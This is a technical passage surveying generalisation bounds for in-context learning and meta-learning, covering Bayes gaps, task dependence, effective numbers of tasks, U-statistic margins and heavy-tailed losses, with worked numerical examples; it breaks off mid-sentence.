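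Wakayama and Suzuki bound the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer. One network turns each example into F numbers, or *features*, which work like a soft histogram: the example spreads a total weight of 1 over F bins. The model averages these histograms over the prompt, and a second network reads the average together with the query. For functions of d inputs, the Bayes gap averaged over all prompt lengths up to m is at most of the order

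$$F^{-2\alpha/(d+1)}+\frac{F}{mT}+\frac1T,$$

leaving out logarithms. The exponent α, at most 1, measures how smoothly the posterior mean changes when the examples change.

The first term is the error from summarising the prompt with a limited number of bins, and it shrinks as F grows. The second is the cost of fitting F features to mT predictions. The third is the cost of having seen only T tasks, which longer prompts cannot reduce. For a fixed F, the second and third terms fall as 1/T instead of 1/√T, because they concern squared distance from the best prediction. But the first term shrinks only if F grows, and with the best choice of F, the first two terms together are of the order

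$$(mT)^{-2\alpha/(d+1+2\alpha)}.$$

When α = 1, halving this takes four times as many examples in total with one input and about 2,900 times as many with 20 inputs.

The result bounds an average over prompt lengths, which limits what it implies for few-shot learning. The gap at each length can't be negative, so the gap at a single length, such as five examples, can be up to m times the average. Multiplying F/(mT) by m gives F/T, which removes the benefit of longer pretraining prompts. Li and colleagues list how to bound the loss at a specific prompt length as an open question for their theory.

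The bound on the Bayes gap depends on a long list of assumptions:

- The T pretraining prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as the test prompts.
- Each prompt's examples are independent once the function is fixed.
- The functions and inputs are bounded, which excludes heavy-tailed tasks, and the model clips its outputs to a fixed range.
- The attention weights are fixed and uniform, so every example counts equally.
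- There are finitely many types of task, and a small change to one example moves the posterior mean only slightly.
- Training finds the weights with the lowest training loss.

Wakayama and Suzuki also ran experiments with a GPT-2-style network, which has ordinary attention. They trained it on prompts from a mixture of linear and non-linear functions for which they could compute the posterior mean exactly. The Bayes gap generally fell as either T or m grew. A formula of the theorem's form explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, compared with 3% for a formula containing only T and 2% for one containing only m. The experiment varied both quantities, so a formula with just one of them was bound to fit badly. The comparison shows that both matter, but Wakayama and Suzuki do not take it as evidence that the exponents are right.

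Wakayama and Suzuki also split the posterior variance into a part that comes from not knowing which type of task produced the prompt and a part that comes from not knowing the particular function. The first part shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate if each example gives, on average, at least a fixed amount of evidence against every wrong type. In the experiment, about three examples were often enough to identify the type, though more noise slowed identification. They conclude that benchmarks with very few examples mainly test whether a model recognises the type of task, while longer prompts also test learning within that type.

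### A floor that more pretraining cannot lower

In this theory, unlimited pretraining reduces the Bayes gap to zero, leaving only the posterior variance. For the noise-free linear prompts with 20 inputs, the remaining error after m examples is 1 − m/20. Two papers from autumn 2026 derive lower bounds on error for much broader families of tasks.

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, consider smooth functions with inputs that lie on or near low-dimensional surfaces, as some researchers believe photographs do. For a single surface of dimension d, the lowest achievable squared error is of the order

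$$m^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

where α now measures the smoothness of the function itself. With α = 1, halving the floor takes 2.8 times as many examples if the surface is a curve, and 64 times as many if it has ten dimensions. If the inputs are spread equally over several separate surfaces, only the examples on the query's own surface help, so m is divided by the number of surfaces.

The proof constructs a difficult task distribution. Each function consists of many small bumps, and an independent coin toss decides whether each bump points up or down. The bumps are so small that a model cannot reliably determine the direction of one from the few examples near it. Pretraining on any number of such functions can teach the model where the bumps are and how large they are, but it must still infer their directions in a new function from only the m examples in the prompt.

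Fu, Wakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Transformers Are Provably Optimal In-Context Generators*, study models that generate an output, such as an image or a robot's movement, instead of predicting a number. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the hardest task distributions in their class, the error is at least of the order

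$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{m}},$$

even if the generator knows Q exactly and has unlimited computing power. Up to a constant factor, that is 0.21 for 100 examples and 0.08 for 1,000. They also prove that a sufficiently large diffusion transformer, with enough pretraining and enough generation steps, reaches this rate.

Both floors are worst cases over task distributions. Seo and Kim point out that if Q always produced the zero function, a model that always answers zero would make no errors. Fu and colleagues' difficult distribution may also change with m, so the floor for any fixed distribution could fall faster. For the linear prompts, for example, the floor reaches zero at 20 examples. These results rule out a general guarantee that enough pretraining makes short prompts sufficient, but they do not give the floor for any particular model or use.

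Not every term that depends on prompt length is a floor of this kind. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, distinguish the m examples per task in pretraining from the k examples in the user's prompt. For functions of d inputs with a single output, the main terms of their bound are

$$T^{-1/s}+m^{-1/(d+1)}+k^{-1/(d+1)},$$

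where s measures the complexity of the task distribution. They note that a larger pretraining budget cannot reduce the last term. But the formula is an upper bound on how much worse the model is than the best predictor for k examples, and no lower bound accompanies it. The last term may therefore come from the method of proof. In the theory of Wakayama and Suzuki, enough pretraining closes the gap to the best predictor at every prompt length.

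A longer prompt also helps only if it contains more information about the task. Repeating one example a hundred times, for instance, adds none. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) considers a user who may want any of a large number of tasks, and compares the information needed to identify the intended task with the information the prompt can convey. For a million equally likely tasks, the paper's lower bound disappears only when the prompt can convey about 19 bits about the task. The paper also mentions that safety constraints and stylistic rules may limit what a prompt can convey, however long it is.

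### From synthetic prompts to text

A language model learns from web pages, books and code that are not divided into tasks. The table compares the main assumptions with both the linear prompts and such a model.

| Assumption | Linear prompts | Language model trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts each item from the earlier ones | yes | yes |
| Tasks are independent draws from one Q | yes, a program draws them | no list of tasks exists, and documents copy one another |
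| Examples are independent once the task is fixed | yes | for randomly chosen examples in a prompt, but not for ordinary text |
| Inputs are bounded | no, they are Gaussian | yes, the vocabulary is finite |
| The loss is bounded | no, squared error has no upper limit | no, the usual loss grows without limit as the correct word's probability approaches zero |
| Test prompts have the training distribution | yes | doubtful, since lists of worked examples are a small part of ordinary text |
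| Attention is uniform | no | no |

Most of this research uses linear prompts, which also break some of the assumptions, yet transformers learn them well. The guarantee does not apply when an assumption is broken, but the model may still succeed.

Tabular models such as TabPFN fit the theory better than language models do, because their training tables are drawn independently and row order usually carries no information. The guarantee still would not cover real tables.

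For language models, the hardest quantity to interpret is T. Wakayama and Suzuki argue that these models train on so much text that the amount can be treated as infinite, which would leave only the posterior variance. Their bound does not support this for inputs as complex as language. If 1,000 numbers describe each input and α = 1, the main term is only 6% smaller with ten trillion examples than with one. The bound may well be too pessimistic, but then evidence that the Bayes gap is negligible has to come from experiments. Fu and colleagues add that observations within one episode depend on one another because they share a hidden task, so the number of tokens does not determine the effective number of training examples. A 100,000-token manual on one subject may count as roughly one task.

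Theorists' simplest reply to the criticism that their prompts are unrealistic is that real transformers behave as the simplified theory predicts. Wakayama and Suzuki's GPT-2-style network did so with ordinary attention. This is reasonable evidence that the theory assumes uniform attention only to make the proof easier, but the network was still trained on artificial functions. According to Wakayama and Suzuki, the obstacle to a full proof is that ordinary attention weights depend on the prompt and link all of its examples. Liu and colleagues allow ordinary attention, but their model ignores word order and their examples are still independent given the task.

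Other work drops the assumption that examples are independent. Li and colleagues extend their bound for training tasks to prompts in which each item depends on the one before, such as the successive positions of a moving object. They require the effect of any disturbance to decay exponentially. Text does not meet this condition, since a name on the first page can determine a word on the fiftieth. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Auto-Regressive Next-Token Prediction*, also criticise the independence assumption, and derive PAC-Bayes bounds for models that predict each token from the preceding ones. Their bounds use topics instead of tasks and cover generalisation to new sequences and new topics. Their experiments include real language data. This setting is closer to how language models are trained, but "topic" is a looser idea than "task", and a model that handles a new topic may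 not be able to learn a new rule from five examples.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats individual tokens as the data, without assuming they are independent. Its bound applies when the preceding text is the same as in training and only the next token is drawn again. The paper argues that this still requires generalisation, because many different words can follow the same text, especially at the start of a sentence. The bound does not cover preceding text that is absent from training, such as a prompt with examples of an unfamiliar task.

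## The assumption that tasks are independent

The guarantees for new tasks tighten as the number of training tasks T grows, but T measures the amount of evidence only if the tasks are independent draws from the task distribution Q. Independence means that, once Q is fixed, knowing some of the tasks gives no information about the others.

Recent bounds still assume that tasks are independent, including Zakerinia and Lampert's fast-rate bounds of 2025. *Learning to Infer* (2026), which applies meta-learning to statistical inference, makes the same assumption and proves a bound that falls roughly as 1/T, where T is the number of independent tasks, not the number of observations within them.

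Whether tasks are independent depends on the choice of Q. Random episodes from 20 test classes are independent if Q covers only those classes, but dependent if Q covers classes in general.

### How correlation limits the evidence

Suppose that the loss on each of T tasks has variance σ² and that any two losses have correlation r. The variance of their sum consists of T variances and T(T − 1) covariances of size rσ². Dividing by T² gives the variance of the average,

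$$\sigma^2\Big(r+\frac{1-r}{T}\Big).$$

The second term vanishes as T grows, but the first does not. However many tasks there are, the variance of the average never falls below r times the variance of one task. The effective number of tasks is

$$T_{\text{eff}}=\frac{T}{1+(T-1)\,r},$$

which stays below 1/r when r is positive.

Even a small correlation between tasks greatly widens the margin of error. With r = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 10 points per task, 600 tasks give about as much information as 19 independent ones. The 95% margin is about ±4.5 points, whereas the usual formula gives ±0.8. Running more episodes does not reveal the error, because whatever the episodes have in common shifts all their scores together and does not affect the spread between them.

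### Where the dependence comes from

In image benchmarks, the most common source of dependence between tasks is building episodes from the same classes. In language benchmarks, several tasks often derive from one dataset or belong to one type. If T tasks fall into equal groups of g, with correlation r within each group and none between groups, the effective number of independent tasks is T/(1 + (g − 1)r). The 119 English test tasks of *Super-NaturalInstructions* fall into 12 categories of about ten tasks each, so a correlation of 0.5 within categories would make them equivalent to about 22 independent tasks.

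Tasks can also arrive in sequence. If each month's electricity demand is a forecasting task, an unusually mild winter affects several tasks in a row.

Finally, a trainer may choose each task based on the model's results on earlier ones, as in a curriculum that moves on to harder problems once the model has solved the easy ones. The tasks then depend on one another, and their distribution usually changes too. This undermines guarantees based on the training-task loss, but it does not affect a test on held-out tasks, as long as those tasks are independent of one another and of the training process.

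### How many tasks 20 classes are worth

Suppose that a benchmark's 20 test classes are independent draws from all the classes a user might meet, and that any five of them make a task. The average score over all 15,504 such tasks is a *U-statistic*, an average of some function over all subsets of a given size. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 how to bound the error of such an average, and Pitcan (2017), in *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics*, gives the proof with explicit constants:

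1. Shuffle the 20 classes and cut them into four groups of five. No class is in two groups, so the four scores are independent.
2. Average the four scores, then average the result over all possible shuffles. This gives exactly the average over all 15,504 tasks.
3. The proof of Hoeffding's ordinary inequality limits the expected value of an exponential function of the error. An exponential curve bends upwards, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Averaging over shuffles therefore cannot make this expected value larger than it is for one shuffle, which is an average of four independent scores.

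For M classes and N-way tasks, the number of disjoint groups, M/N rounded down, replaces the number of episodes:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\lfloor M/N\rfloor}}.$$

The table gives the margins for 5-way tasks at 95% confidence, with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Classes | Possible sets of five | Disjoint groups | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15,504 | 4 | 0.68 |
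| 64 | 7.6 million | 12 | 0.39 |
| 160 | 820 million | 32 | 0.24 |
| 351 | 43 billion | 70 | 0.16 |
| 925 | 5.6 trillion | 185 | 0.10 |

With 20 classes, a measured accuracy of 50% is consistent with any true accuracy, and a measured accuracy of 76% guarantees only that the true accuracy is above 8%.

These margins assume that the tester has scored every possible task. Pitcan also gives a version for randomly drawn subsets, which adds a second term for the sampling of episodes. With 20 classes and 600 episodes, the first term is 0.74 and the second is 0.06, and adding episodes shrinks only the second.

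For training classes, the bound must also account for the meta-learner's choice among candidates. With a million candidates and 1,000 independent tasks, the finite-list formula limits the gap to about 0.09. If the tasks all come from 64 classes and the claim is about classes in general, the formula uses 12 instead of 1,000, and the limit rises to 0.85.

The rounding down is unnecessary. *Learning from networked examples* (2014) removed it for independent draws, and *Removing the floor from Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for finite-population U-statistics* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed it for draws without replacement from a finite population. The second case is closer to a real benchmark, whose designer picks different classes from a fixed collection. Counting the 64 classes as 12.8 groups instead of 12 only lowers the margin from 0.39 to 0.38, and the margin for 20 classes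 doesn't change.

Neither version applies to classes that a designer chose by category. tieredImageNet, for example, puts related classes in the test set together, so even counting classes overstates the amount of evidence.

### Why the measured variation is smaller

The count of four is not always too low. Suppose each class has its own difficulty and the accuracy on a task is the average for its five classes. Then the accuracies on two random tasks from the same 20 classes have a correlation of 5/20, or 0.25, and the effective number of tasks can't exceed 1/0.25 = 4. With 64 classes, the same calculation gives 12.8, the figure from Ai and colleagues.

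Yet the margin of 0.68 is about 14 times the ±4.9 points implied by the class-resampling experiment of Setlur and colleagues. Most of the difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a standard deviation of 0.5 between tasks. For the prototypical network of 2017, the standard deviation between episodes was about 0.08, roughly a sixth of that. A further factor of 1.4 arises because the inequality holds for every distribution, while the usual calculation relies on a normal approximation.

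That leaves a factor of about 1.6, a rough figure because the two experiments used different networks. Part of this factor probably comes from combinations of classes. Two similar dog breeds make a task hard only when they occur together, and few of the 15,504 tasks contain both. The effects of particular combinations therefore largely cancel in the overall average, but the proof does not account for this cancellation because it is based on only four groups at a time.

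Pitcan measured both kinds of slack in a simulation with 200,000 samples of each size. For the sample variance, which averages over pairs of observations, Hoeffding's bound was about 6.6 times as wide as the actual 95% range. Bernstein's bound, which uses the function's true variance instead of its range, was 2.8 times as wide with 5,000 observations. For a function in which only the combination of two observations mattered, Bernstein's bound was 15 times as wide as the actual range with 50 observations and about 100 times as wide with 5,000.

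In the 20-class example, the Bernstein inequality of Ai and colleagues would lower the guaranteed margin from 0.68 to 0.26 if the standard deviation were 0.08 and the accuracy were near one half. They point out that the true variance is usually unknown, so a tester would have to estimate it from the same few classes.

### Drawing a graph of the dependence

Some guarantees need only a weaker condition than independence. Pentina and Lampert (2015), in *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, keep a single task distribution but let some tasks depend on others. Their example is predicting the results of chess games, where two games are dependent if they share a player.

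The analyst draws a graph with a point for each task and a line between any two that are dependent, then sorts the tasks into sets with no lines inside them. Within each set, the tasks are independent and the ordinary proof works. If w is the number of sets, the task-level part of the bound falls as

$$\sqrt{w/T}$$

instead of 1/√T, apart from logarithms. (A task may also belong partly to several sets, which can make w smaller.)

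A tournament in which each of 20 players meets every other once has 190 games, which can be split into 19 rounds of ten with nobody playing twice in a round. So w is 19, and the 190 games count as ten independent tasks, the same number that the U-statistic method gives for pairs drawn from 20 players. However, the constants are so large that at δ = 0.05 this part of the bound alone exceeds 2 for the tournament, on a loss scale from 0 to 1.

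The method also treats a line between two tasks the same whether they are near copies or barely related. If the same annotators labelled all the data, every task may depend slightly on every other, in which case w equals T and the guarantee is vacuous. Pentina and Lampert note that leaving out heavily connected tasks can sometimes tighten the bound, as long as the analyst chooses them before seeing the data.

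### Environments that change in a regular way

In the same paper, they consider a task distribution that changes at every step and may depend on what came before. No single starting point can then suit all tasks, so the meta-learner instead chooses a *transfer algorithm*, a rule for using the previous task's data on the current task.

If the expected error of each transfer algorithm stays the same throughout the sequence of tasks, whatever the earlier tasks were, the task-level part of the bound falls as 1/√(T − 1), almost as fast as for independent tasks.

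Their illustration uses points in a plane whose distribution rotates by 30 degrees between consecutive tasks. The transfer algorithm rotates the previous task's data by some angle and trains on both datasets together, and the meta-learner chooses the angle by minimising the bound. With ten examples per task and at most 11 tasks, the average error on the next task was 14.2%, compared with 15.0% without transfer and 13.5% with the correct angle. Minimising the bound therefore achieved about half of the possible reduction in error, although the bound is above 1 for so few tasks at δ = 0.05.

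The condition is strict. It holds here because the rotation is constant, but if the data began to rotate faster, an angle that had worked on all earlier tasks would fail on the next. Zakerinia and colleagues call the assumptions "rather restrictive".

### Tasks that forget the past

A sequence is *mixing* if the distant past has little influence on the present. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, state their results for data points, but a whole episode can serve as one data point. The sequence must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. In addition, anyone who knows everything up to d steps ago must still expect a loss within φ_d of the long-run average. (Only losses below that average matter for the bound.) For a fixed learner with losses between 0 and 1, the population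 loss then exceeds the observed average by at most

$$\varphi_d+\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(1/\delta)}{T}},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof treats every d-th task as nearly independent, so a larger d reduces the first term but leaves fewer tasks for the second. A learner chosen after seeing the tasks adds a further term that also grows with d.

If φ_d shrinks exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 every τ steps, the effective number of tasks is roughly T/τ, ignoring a logarithm. With 1,000 tasks, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, their recommended d is 35 and the margin is 0.46, compared with the 0.08 their formula gives for independent tasks.

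Slower decay in φ_d changes how fast the margin shrinks as the number of tasks, T, grows. If φ_d falls only in proportion to 1/d, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many tasks instead of four times as many.

Unlike the graph method, this condition accounts for the strength of the dependence. If a small, persistent disturbance is added to otherwise independent losses, φ_d is small because the disturbance is small. However, φ_d has to be known or assumed, and a short sequence provides little evidence about long memory. Requiring stationarity also rules out most curricula.

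### Guarantees without a task distribution

*Regret* bounds assume no distribution over tasks. They compare a learner's losses on a sequence of tasks with those of the best fixed choice in hindsight for that sequence. *Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning* (Alquier, Mai and Pontil, 2016) starts with K candidate representations, which are ways of turning inputs into features. The meta-learner gives each a weight, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and uses it for the next task. It then multiplies every candidate's weight by a factor that shrinks as that candidate's loss on the task increases.

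For losses between 0 and 1, the expected average loss exceeds that of the best single representation by at most

$$\beta(m)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{2T}}.$$

Here β(m) is the regret of the learner used within each task, typically of order 1/√m or, for some losses, 1/m. The bound compares the learner with the best representation, combined with the ideal predictor for each task. With a million candidates and 1,000 tasks, the second term is 0.08, about the same as the finite-list bound for independent tasks. The bound holds for any sequence of tasks, including one that a trainer chooses in response to the learner's results.

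The guarantee covers only the tasks in the sequence. The next task may be entirely different, and even the best representation in hindsight may be poor. To draw conclusions about a new task, Alquier and colleagues again assume that tasks are drawn independently from Q. Their method also requires a lot of computation, because updating the weights means running every candidate on every task.

Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar (2019), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods*, derive methods that, like MAML, learn a starting point for gradient descent, but need less computation. In the simplest version, each task starts from the average of the best weights for the earlier tasks. Without meta-learning, the regret per example is of order D/√m, where D is the size of the space of possible weights and m is the number of examples per task. With enough tasks, D is replaced by V, which measures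 how far the tasks' best weights lie from their average. If V is a tenth of D, the regret falls about tenfold. The analysis requires the loss to be a convex function of the weights, which is not true of neural networks.

If the best starting point moves over time, the comparison can use a moving target instead of a fixed one. *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (2026), on restoring electricity after outages, gives such a bound, with total regret over T tasks of order

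$$\sqrt{T(1+C)},$$

where C limits the total distance that the target moves. If C stays fixed, the average regret per task still falls as 1/√T. If the target moves by a constant amount at every task, C grows in proportion to T and this bound on the average does not fall at all.

*Beyond Task Diversity* (2025) concerns linear bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the reward for that action. Earlier methods for learning tasks in sequence assumed that the tasks were diverse enough to reveal all the features they share. The new bound drops this assumption, but with d inputs and k shared features, the learner in effect sacrifices about kd tasks to learn the features. The bound improves on learning each task separately only if each task has far more than d² rounds. With 20 inputs, that means far more than 400 rounds per task, so the guarantee is of little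 use for few-shot learning.

### Splitting at the independent unit

An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by splitting the data by whatever is independent, such as writers, patients or source datasets. In the chess tournament, that means holding out players. If five of the 20 are held out, ten games are between held-out players and 105 are between training players. The evaluator has to discard the other 75, which pair a held-out player with a training player. A random split of the games would keep all 190, but nearly every test game would involve players from training. For tasks that arrive in sequence, the evaluator can leave a gap between the training and test periods that is longer than the time over which tasks depend on each other.

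Evaluations should report the number of independent units alongside the score. Theorists count units in a similar way in contrastive learning, where a training item consists of two examples of one class and k examples of other classes. Hieu and Ledent (2025), in *Generalization Analysis for Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning under Non-IID Settings*, count the largest number of items that can be formed without sharing any examples. If a class has 100 photographs, the other classes have 900 and k is 10, that number is 50, although far more combinations are possible. A follow-up, *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), states its data requirements directly as a number of labelled examples.

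The number of independent tasks to report depends on the claim. Setlur and colleagues tested their shoe models on 25,000 tasks, each defined by two of 36 attributes. For a claim about shoppers who choose among only those attributes, the tasks are independent draws, so the right number is 25,000. For a claim about shoe attributes in general, the right number is 18, because 36 attributes can form at most 18 pairs with no attribute in common. Even 18 assumes that the 36 attributes were picked at random.

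## The assumption that losses are bounded

In the finite-list proof, the bounded loss limits how much any one task can add to the average, so missing a few very rare tasks in training hardly matters. The margin of error is B times as wide for a loss that can reach B as for one that can reach only 1. If the loss has no limit, very rare tasks can account for the whole population loss.

### A rare task that the training set misses

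Suppose one task in 10,000 has a loss of 10,000 and all the others have a loss of zero. The population loss is then 1. The probability that 1,000 independent training tasks all miss the bad one is

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\Big)^{1{,}000}\approx 0.905.$$

About 90% of training sets therefore show a loss of exactly zero, and the rest show a loss of 10 or more. The training-task loss is right on average but never close to the true value. In the zero-loss sets, the data don't reveal the problem, because the scores have no spread and the usual confidence interval is 0 ± 0. Even the average over the worst 1% of the sampled tasks is zero. A meta-learner choosing between this learner and a better one with a loss of 0.5 on every task would pick this one nine times out of ten.

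If one task in 10,000 is bad, a sample of about 30,000 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one. But for any number of tasks T, a bad task could have probability 1/(10T) and a loss of 10T. It would add 1 to the expected loss, yet the sample would miss it at least 90% of the time. No useful margin that depends only on T and δ can therefore hold for every unbounded loss, so a guarantee needs some other assumption about how large losses get or how often large losses occur.

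### Which losses have a limit

The classification error reported on image benchmarks is bounded, but most classifiers are trained to minimise an unbounded loss, usually the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The log loss is 0.7 when p is one half and 13.8 when p is one in a million.

Squared error is unbounded if the task weights are Gaussian, as in the linear prompts of Garg and colleagues, but this hardly matters in practice because very large losses are so rare. For a learner that always answers zero, the expected loss on a task is the sum of its 20 squared weights. About one task in 200 has more than twice the average loss, but only about one in 800 billion has more than five times the average. Unbounded loss is a problem when extreme tasks are much more common.

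### Clipping

The strongest substitute is to impose a limit, for example by capping the loss at c and analysing min(ℓ, c) instead of ℓ. The standard proof then works, but it bounds the capped loss, not the original one. With a cap of 1, the population loss in the example falls from 1 to 0.0001, so a correct guarantee that the capped loss is small would miss 99.99% of the real loss.

The other way is to clip the model's outputs. The guarantee then covers the real loss of the clipped model, if that loss is bounded. For squared error, the true values must also be bounded, as they are in the theory of Wakayama and Suzuki. Clipping would not help with the linear prompts, because a model whose outputs stay between −10 and 10 has a squared error of at least 8,100 when the true value is 100.

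Clipping a network's predicted probabilities away from zero bounds its log loss. *Learning to Infer* trains networks to decide which of K statistical models produced a dataset of m observations, and keeps every predicted probability at or above 1/(Km). With 10 models and 1,000 observations, the loss cannot exceed ln 10,000, or about 9.2. The paper also shows that this clipping raises the expected loss by at most K/m, which is 0.01 in this example.

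### Sub-Gaussian losses

The mutual-information bound of Wen and colleagues allows unbounded losses that are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large deviations from the mean are about as rare as under a Gaussian distribution. Formally, if z is the loss on a random task and L its expected value, there must be a number σ such that, for every s,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{s(z-L)}\big]\le e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

This replaces the factor exp(s²/8) in the finite-list proof. The rest of the proof is unchanged, and for K candidates it gives

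$$|\hat L(A_k)-L(A_k)|\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K/\delta)}{T}}.$$

With Gaussian weights, a learner that always predicts zero meets the condition under absolute error but not under squared error, because the square of a Gaussian variable has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The rare-task example meets it, as every bounded loss does, but its σ is about 2,330, while its standard deviation is only 100. With 1,000 tasks and 95% confidence, the population loss could therefore exceed the training-task loss by up to 180, or by up to 387 if the bound uses only the range of the loss. Both bounds are valid, but they are useless when the true population loss is 1.

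### Bernstein conditions and the faster rate

A *Bernstein condition* limits all the moments of a loss, meaning the averages of its powers, but lets them grow quickly enough to allow exponential tails. The version in *Learning to Infer* concerns the excess loss h, which is the network's loss on a task minus the loss of the best possible rule on the same task. For some constants κ and c and every whole number k from 2 upwards, it requires

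$$\mathbb{E}|h|^k\le\kappa\,k!\,c^{\,k-1}\,\mathbb{E}[h].$$

The factor E[h] on the right makes a faster rate possible. For k = 2, the condition limits the variance of the excess loss to a multiple of its mean, so a network close to the best rule also has an excess loss that is easy to measure. The error in measuring it over T tasks is of the order √(c E[h]/T). A network can do well in training by luck only if its true excess loss is no larger than this error, which means that E[h] is at most of the order c/T. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a term for imperfect optimisation, the trained network satisfies

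$$\mathbb{E}[h]\le 3\,h_{\min}+(8\kappa+16)\,c\,\frac{W\Lambda+\ln(2/\delta)}{T},$$

where h_min is the smallest expected excess loss that any network in the class achieves, W is the number of weights and Λ is a logarithmic factor.

For squared error, the condition follows from a short calculation. Let F be the network's estimate, F\* the posterior mean and θ the true value, all within an interval of length D. Then

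$$h=(F-\theta)^2-(F^*-\theta)^2=(F-F^*)(F+F^*-2\theta),$$

so |h| is at most 2D|F − F\*|. The expected value of h is the average of (F − F\*)², and the average of h² is therefore at most 4D² times E[h]. This argument still relies on keeping estimates and true values within fixed limits.

The log loss shows that the condition is weaker than boundedness. If clipping keeps every probability the network assigns at or above e^(−b), the network's loss can exceed the best rule's by at most b. But it can be lower by any amount when the best rule assigns the correct label a probability close to zero. The paper proves that the condition still holds, with c = b.

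The faster rate matters here because the squared error of a good classical estimator falls as 1/m, and the network's excess error must be smaller than that to match it. This would take more than m² tasks per weight at a rate of 1/√T, compared with somewhat more than m at a rate of 1/T. For less demanding targets, the constants in the bound cancel this advantage. If D is 1, the multiplier in the bound is 32, and the faster rate requires fewer tasks than the ordinary one only when the target excess loss is below about 1/16.

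### Losses with only a few finite moments

Some distributions produce extreme values so often that their higher moments are infinite. *Student's t-distribution* resembles a Gaussian in the middle, but its density at large values falls only as a power of the distance from the centre. That power is set by the degrees of freedom, ν. A smaller ν means heavier tails, and ν = ∞ gives the Gaussian. For finite ν, moments of order ν and above are infinite, so the distribution meets none of the conditions described so far.

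For a loss that cannot be negative, two moments are enough to limit how far the training-task loss falls below the population loss. If v is an upper limit on the average squared loss, then for K candidates,

$$L(A_k)-\hat L(A_k)\le\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(K/\delta)}{T}}.$$

The proof differs from the finite-list proof only in its third line, which uses e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0. In the rare-task example, v is 10,000 and the margin for a single learner is 7.7 instead of 180. However, calculating this margin requires knowing v, and in 90% of training sets an estimate of v from the data would be zero.

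Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a bound for in-context learners that allows heavy-tailed tasks and also drops the assumption that a task's examples are independent. The tasks themselves are still independent draws from Q. Each task is a list of numbers θ, which generates a sequence of m items, and the model predicts each item from the earlier ones. The theorem has three main assumptions:

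- **Moments.** The average of ‖θ‖^q, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, is finite for some whole number q of at least 2.
- **Dependence.** Changing one item shifts the distribution of any later item by at most B(1 + ‖θ‖), and changing the task from θ to θ′ shifts the distribution of each item by at most A‖θ − θ′‖. The shift is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
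- **Regularity.** Changing one item in the sequence changes the model's predictions, averaged over all positions, by at most L times the size of the change. The loss changes by no more than the prediction does. Given the task and the earlier items, each new item is sub-Gaussian.

Heavy tails can therefore enter only through the choice of task. With probability at least 1 − δ, for δ below about 0.135, the generalisation gap is at most of the order

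$$\frac{L\sqrt m}{\sqrt T}\,\big(1+A\sqrt m+Bm\big)\times
\begin{cases}
(\ln 1/\delta)^{3/2} & \text{if }\delta\ge Te^{-q},\\[2pt]
\delta^{-1/q} & \text{if }\delta<Te^{-q}.
\end{cases}$$

In the first case, the bound grows only slowly as the required confidence increases, as it does for light tails. In the second, how fast it grows depends on q. With 1,000 tasks and δ = 0.05, the first case requires at least ten finite moments, so all three t-distributions in the table fall into the second. The table assumes one weight with variance 1. Its third column gives v from the two-moment bound, which is the average of the squared loss, for a learner that always predicts zero and is scored by squared error.

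| Distribution of the weight | Largest q | Average squared loss | Factor at δ = 0.05 | Factor at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t, ν = 10 | 9 | 4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| t, ν = 5 | 4 | 9 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| t, ν = 3 | 2 | infinite | 4.5 | 31.6 |

All moments of a Gaussian are finite, so the theorem applies with any q, and the average squared loss is 3. Going from ν = 10 to ν = 3 at δ = 0.05 roughly triples the factor, and offsetting that increase takes about ten times as many tasks.

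The formula leaves out a term for the size of the model class, and this term is a serious obstacle for neural networks. For K candidate models, it can grow as K^(1/q). With a million candidates and q = 2, that is a factor of 1,000, compared with √(ln K), or about 3.7, for a bounded loss. With W freely adjustable weights, the term is an integral that is infinite unless q is larger than W. The full bound as it stands therefore gives no guarantee for a transformer trained on tasks from a t-distribution with ν = 3.

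### Longer sequences need more tasks

The bound falls as 1/√T but grows with m. If L, A and B stay fixed, the largest term is proportional to m^(3/2)/√T, so doubling the sequence length m requires eight times as many tasks T to keep that term the same. If the items are independent once the task is fixed, B is zero and doubling m requires four times as many tasks. Azizian and Hasan conclude that T generally has to be much larger than m.

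Part of this growth comes from treating L as fixed. For a learner that predicts the average of the earlier items, L is only about (1 + ln m)/m, because a single item has little influence on a long average. If the items are independent, the bound then barely changes with m.

The paper's appendix extends the analysis to training sets with several sequences from each task, where every term falls as the number of sequences per task grows. This can't be right in general, because in the earlier case where all examples of a task have the same answer, further sequences would only be copies.

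### Heavy tails help with unusual tasks

Heavy tails also have an advantage. Azizian and Hasan prove that an ideal Bayesian predictor's error in identifying the task has a leading term proportional to

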